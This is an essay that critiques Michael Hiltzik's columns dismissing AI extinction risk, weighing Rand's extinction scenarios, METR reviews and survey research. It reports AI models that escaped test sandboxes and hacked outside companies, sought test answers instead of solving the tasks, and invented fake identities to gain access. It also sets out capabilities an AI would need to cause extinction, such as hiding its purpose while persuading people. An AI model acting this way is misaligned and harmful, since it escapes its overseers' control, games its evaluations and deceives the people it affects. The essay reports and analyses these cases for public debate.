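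Hiltzik is most convincing when he treats a motive as a reason to look for evidence. He could list the dates carmakers had missed on their promises of driverless cars, so he didn't need to know what they stood to gain from those promises. Perelman's nonsense essays likewise exposed the flaws in the grading programs, regardless of the finances of the companies that sold them.

Hiltzik's column on GPT-5 is weaker because it treats one company's overselling as evidence about the whole field. Todd's scoring of AI forecasts suggests that the people with the most to gain are often also the people who know the most. Readers who simply believed the opposite of what the executives said would have made very poor forecasts.

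In copyright law, by contrast, courts have to consider money. US law allows some copying without permission as fair use, and judges consider, among other things, whether the use is commercial and whether it harms the market for the original. Butterick (2026), in *Big AI to humanity*, counts 142 US lawsuits over the use of copyrighted works in AI training. He is a programmer and lawyer who found in 2022 that AI companies had his works in their training data, and he now represents plaintiffs in eight of the cases. In early September 2026, in a statement filed in the litigation against OpenAI, the US government supported the view that such training is fair use.

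Butterick discloses his stake at the start, as he should. Hiltzik and other book authors also have an interest in the outcome. That is a good reason to read their arguments carefully, but the courts will still have to decide whether AI training damages the market for their work.

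## His argument against warnings of human extinction

Two open letters brought the idea that AI could wipe out humanity to a wide public in 2023. In March, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute called for a pause on "giant AI experiments". According to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, its letter asked, "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" Two months later, hundreds of scientists, executives and other prominent people signed a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

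Hiltzik had rejected the idea by January 2024, in the column with the "Not on your life" headline. The editors of Nature also objected, telling readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and discusses. Soon after the second letter, Olson, in *We should worry more about AI's creators than AI itself*, described the warnings as partly marketing and partly an attempt to avoid scrutiny. Hiltzik, who later faulted her book for asking too few questions, defended almost exactly the same thesis as her headline in October 2026.

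### The October 2026 column

By then the subject was back on the front pages. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September after a few months and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), agreed with him and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC this figure was "not unreasonable".

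Hiltzik writes, "No, AI is not poised to extinguish humankind." He calls extinction forecasts prophecies and says everything AI does traces back to people. He blames human carelessness for the hacking incidents that alarmed the public that summer. He also thinks talk of doom distracts from harm the industry is already doing.

He mentions the awkward fact that a leaked draft of Anthropic's prospectus for its share sale warned of "existential risks to humanity". The term covers extinction and any comparably permanent loss of humanity's future. But the warning is weak evidence either way, because companies list even remote dangers in a prospectus, since investors can sue over hidden risks.

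### Prophecies and probabilities

Hiltzik takes the word "prophecies" from Michael Vermeer of Rand, who objects that every extinction forecast "involves critical untestable assumptions" about how events will unfold. This is a fair criticism of Hubinger's number. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) points out that "10%" sounds scientific although no data support it. *The Doom Franchise* (Recht, 2026) compares today's forecasters to those who, around 1970, predicted mass famine and later backed up the prediction with computer simulations, whose charts made the forecasts look more objective than they were.

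Estimates of the risk also vary widely. Vermeer writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that forecasters often put the chance of extinction by 2100 between 0 and 10%. Hubinger's figure is above 10% and covers only ten years. Estimates this far apart are best read as personal judgments.

But a confident "no" is also a forecast. It depends on assumptions about how capable AI will become and how well people will supervise it, which Hiltzik can't test any more than Hubinger can. If nobody can estimate the risk, readers have no good reason to believe either 10% or a figure near zero.

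Davila Montenegro (2026) agrees in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* that nobody has shown scientifically that humans will be extinct by 2030. He adds that researchers can still study the mechanisms, test the components and ask forecasters which observations would change their minds. A successful cyberattack by an AI system, for instance, is evidence about cyberattacks, but concluding that AI will cause extinction takes several more steps, and each needs its own argument.

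### Rand's three scenarios

Vermeer and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, tried to work out some of those steps. Their 2025 report for Rand started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They asked whether AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try. They did not count the collapse of civilization as extinction if some people survived.

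Nuclear war did not meet that standard. The world has more than 12,000 warheads, and Vermeer explains that even if AI launched them all, some people would probably survive the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter. There are too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs.

The team judged a pandemic a plausible extinction threat. A single pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. But someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it reached, and AI could help spread it quickly around the world. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves, so the attacker would have to find another way to kill them.

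Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone either, because people could move toward the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer says a few hundred megatons of them would make the whole planet uninhabitable. That is less than the world's annual plastic production, but whoever made the gases would have to hide the work from international monitors.

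Hiltzik gets the main point of this research wrong. He reports that the team said extinction threats "cannot be ruled out", then adds that they thought the threats probably should be ruled out. But in his own article, Vermeer calls one of the three scenarios plausible, describes how another could work, and concludes, "It is not absurd to say it could."

Hiltzik's argument is stronger when he says that all three scenarios require human action and that an attacker would face serious constraints. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) likewise reports that Rand thought AI currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own. But the people involved would not have to want extinction, or even know about it. A chemical worker who filled an order without knowing its purpose would supply the human action Hiltzik says is required. Vermeer lists four things an AI system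 would need: the objective of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and the ability to keep operating after society collapsed.

Researchers can test parts of this list now. Vermeer writes that developers have already observed AI with a capacity for scheming and deception, and that someone could plausibly build a system with all four capabilities, "perhaps even unintentionally". It is harder to turn the list into a probability. If each capability had a 50% chance of appearing and the four were independent, the chance of getting all four would be about 6%. If a single advance in AI brought all four together, the chance would be close to 50%. For this reason, Davila Montenegro warns against multiplying guesses.

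Vermeer doesn't want to stop AI development, because he thinks people value its benefits too much to give them up over a highly uncertain catastrophe. He would rather reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict the most potent greenhouse gases, watch for pandemics more closely and fund AI safety research. He isn't panicking, but these measures go well beyond Hiltzik's advice to "get a grip".

### Human origin and human control

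"Nothing AI does happens entirely on its own," Hiltzik writes. This is obviously true in the sense that people build the systems, supply the data and switch on the computers. But people can be responsible for something they no longer control, as engineers can be when a dam they built breaks. Hiltzik himself says that AI systems are still under their handlers' control and, in the same sentence, that the handlers have "taken their eyes off the ball", which suggests that they may be able to control the systems but are not doing so.

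Hiltzik discusses incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. During internal tests of the models' cybersecurity skills, the companies' models had broken out of test environments, reached the internet and hacked outside companies. OpenAI's Sam Altman blamed rogue agents, while Anthropic blamed human error involving a partner that helped run its tests. Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) adds that a British government institute later reported agents inventing fake online identities to gain improper access to people and companies.

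Hiltzik agrees with Anthropic's kind of explanation. He reports that OpenAI had deliberately disabled software guardrails before its models broke into Hugging Face, and he attributes other hacks to inattention. He quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who writes that "the blame lies with the humans who failed at engineering safe testing conditions". In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says that basic engineering practices would have prevented the breach, and that talk of rogue machines conveniently spares OpenAI the blame while making its models look powerful.

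They are probably right about the blame, and Hiltzik is right to insist on it. But the missing guardrails explain only why the models were free to attack, not why they attacked a real company that nobody had asked them to touch. *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (Schneier on Security, 2026) says the models were looking for the answers to the test, which was easier than solving the puzzles. The article calls the episode a major security failure that OpenAI turned into publicity, but it also takes the danger seriously. It compares the models to a genie that grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted. This comparison doesn't assume that the models have minds of their own, so Hiltzik's complaint about anthropomorphism doesn't apply to it.

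Some writers thought skeptics were missing the significance of the breach. *A big week for AI denialism*, a Platformer column by a writer who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, describes the breach as the first publicly known case of an autonomous system of AI agents designing and carrying out such an attack. Hiltzik could accept this description without changing his view of who was at fault.

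Safety researchers have also warned about careless developers. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), another Rand report, urged developers to build stronger safety cultures and more secure systems the year before the breaches. Coxon was also complaining about people when he said that Anthropic and OpenAI were not acting responsibly and were "gambling with our lives". Hiltzik set out to refute Coxon, but his evidence that the companies left dangerous systems unattended supports Coxon's complaint.

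Two reviews by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, support his conclusion better than his argument does. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the company's safeguards or training. They had read only Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed the review, though it removed nothing.

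In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) used much more private data. It looked at the danger that AI will speed up the development of more powerful AI. METR again judged that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Hiltzik was probably right that AI was not "poised" to kill everyone in 2026. But if a system is safe mainly because it is weak, it will become less safe as it grows more capable. He gives no reason in his column to expect human supervision to improve at the same pace, and his examples of negligence suggest it may not.

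### Credit for discoveries

Hiltzik offers two scientific disputes as further proof that AI depends on people. OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for how fluids move. A mathematician who had been working on the problem essentially accused the company of plagiarism, possibly because he and his colleagues had used an OpenAI system. OpenAI denied this but said it could not rule out that "de-identified data" from their use had helped improve its models.

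The other dispute concerns Anthropic's announcement that Claude had discovered a new enzyme. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his team had already found the pattern and revealed it to Claude while using the model in their work. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication and that Claude had not learned from users' conversations.

As Hiltzik reports them, both disputes are about who deserves credit, and neither critic says the result is wrong. If the accusations are true, the systems were less original than the companies claimed, and the researchers have a serious grievance. But a system that can turn unfinished human work into a correct solution of a famous problem is still very capable. Originality hardly matters for extinction risk. In Rand's pandemic scenario, an AI system that assembled a pathogen from other people's discoveries would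 be as dangerous as one that made the discoveries itself.

### Whether doom talk distracts

Hiltzik says warnings like Coxon's distract from present harms, including job losses and the environmental damage done by data centers. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested a version of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

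Each participant in the three treatment groups read five news headlines with short introductions, which ChatGPT had rewritten from real articles in the style of the New York Times. One group read about AI's existential threats, another about its immediate harms and the third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated the risks of AI, including how capable AI was of causing them and how serious the effects would be.

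The existential headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first study they raised the belief that AI could cause such harms by 0.18 points. People in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

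One result gave Hiltzik's argument some support. In the second study, people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so three or four would look significant by chance at the usual 5% level even if none of the effects were real. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed significance, and it did not appear again in the larger third study.

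The experiments are good evidence that a few frightening headlines don't make people stop caring about present harms. But Hiltzik's claim is broader. He complains that nearly every news site and cable show has "taken the doomball and run with it", and that politicians are competing to propose laws. Asking people to rate job losses reminds them of job losses, so a survey can't show what they would have thought about on their own. It also can't show how editors divide limited space or how legislators spend limited time. In a summary from the University of Zurich, Hoes put the finding cautiously, saying that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

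Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, is as sure as Hiltzik that AI won't exterminate humanity, but he thinks the fear that it will may help the movement against big technology companies. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues instead that extinction warnings have failed to mobilize people for long. Its message tests with 1,063 people supported talking about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. That is a good reason for Hiltzik to write about data centers and layoffs, but it doesn't mean that anyone who writes about extinction is hindering him.

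Many of the remedies overlap too. Vermeer argues that responsible development would reduce both the extinction risk and the smaller, more certain harms. If negligence caused the hacking incidents, rules for how companies test dangerous models would address the problem Hiltzik describes, whatever a legislator believes about extinction. Some of the proposed laws might make the people he worries about more careful, though he treats the rush to pass them as a symptom of panic.

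### Two ways to distrust the industry

The science writer Philip Ball comes closest to Hiltzik's position. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026), he argues that the AI industry imposed the extinction story on everyone else and that journalists accept it because they assume the people who make the technology must know best. A month earlier, in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, he claimed that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators.

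The people giving the warnings don't fit this account neatly. Coxon gave up his job, and Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. Ball answers that the industry has come to believe its own myth. He may be right, but his explanation is as hard to test as the forecasts, because it covers both the people who profit from a claim and those who quit over it.

The left-wing magazine Current Affairs is at least as hostile to AI companies as Hiltzik is, but it reaches a different conclusion. Its article *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* argues that AI clearly risks many kinds of catastrophic harm, whether or not it leads to extinction, and asks why "ruthless private companies" should have such power over the future. Hiltzik concludes that the public should calm down about extinction. But if the companies' managers are as careless as he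 says, the public has more reason to worry about what they build next.
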